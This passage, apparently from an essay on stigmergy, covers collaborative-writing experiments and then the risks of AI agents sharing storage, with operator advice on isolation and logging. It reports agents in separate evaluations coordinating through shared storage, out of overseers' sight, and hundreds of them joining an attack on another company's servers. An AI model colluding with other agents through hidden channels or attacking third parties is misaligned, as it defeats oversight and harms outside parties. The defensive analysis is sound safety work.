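One task was to write a story with no given setting or plot. Characters appeared and vanished in different parts of the document. Participants found it hard to keep track, but they also repaired inconsistencies and connected fragments. The other task, a discussion paper on stigmergy, went more easily because people could work on separate topics such as definitions or open questions, though the paper still had gaps, repetitions and inconsistent terms. Heylighen and colleagues judge the results remarkably creative but not very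 coherent.

The story had problems for the same reason as Pugachev's timer. A change to a character in one scene affects every later scene, and a writer working on another part may not see the change. The demonstrations didn't include a group that could talk, so we can't tell whether talking would have helped or whether an hour was too short.

Heylighen and colleagues propose metamarks, which are short notes such as "add example" or "reorganize this section". A metamark is a marker trace made of words, so it can describe a missing passage, whereas a work trace shows only what is already there. But a metamark that calls for a better ending doesn't specify what the ending should be.

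### Running many agents on shared infrastructure

Companies often run many agents on the same computers, with common caches, folders and memory services. Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a medium for traces, though operators may regard it as storage. In July 2026, agents in separate evaluations at OpenAI used shared storage to organise themselves, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on another company's servers.

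Abrahamsson and colleagues advise operators to treat shared storage as a communication channel by default. Agents that are not supposed to share information need separate stores. A model that seldom coordinates in tests is not a safe exception, because such models coordinated at once when the store already held a useful entry. A routine instruction to check the workspace again can also trigger coordination, so a test that omits the instructions agents will have in use may miss it.

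Accidental sharing can also spoil ordinary work. In one set of runs, gpt-5-nano agents read another agent's entries 76 times. In 61 of those reads, the agent was looking for a value it had saved itself under a name such as "calc" or "temp", but another agent had since overwritten it. Giving each agent its own set of names prevents this.

A log of who wrote and read each entry would let an operator detect when information passes between agents. The operator should leave out cases like gpt-5-nano's, which look like coordination but are collisions. Showing the agents who wrote each entry would help them too. In the test where the partner's result was already in the store, they almost always relied on it, though it had no author. The entry was always correct, so we don't know how often they would have caught a false one, but Hecker's robots and the ants misled by "detractors" suggest that we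 shouldn't count on them to do so.

Separate stores are a disadvantage where agents could help one another, as Argon 4's scores with and without the board show. To encourage cooperation, an operator can ask agents to save intermediate results and to look again before they finish. This works best when the work divides into independent parts. Edwards-Alexander also recommends keeping the agents' progress notes apart from the code repository, so that they can update them often without triggering tests each time.

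Checking each agent separately isn't enough in either case. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that agents which behave well individually may not behave well as a group, and that developers should put as much effort into the conditions under which agents interact as into the agents themselves. The pairs in Abrahamsson's experiment are a harmless example. Each agent did its own sum and used the store as its instructions suggested, and an inspector could not have told from one agent's instructions that information would pass between the two.
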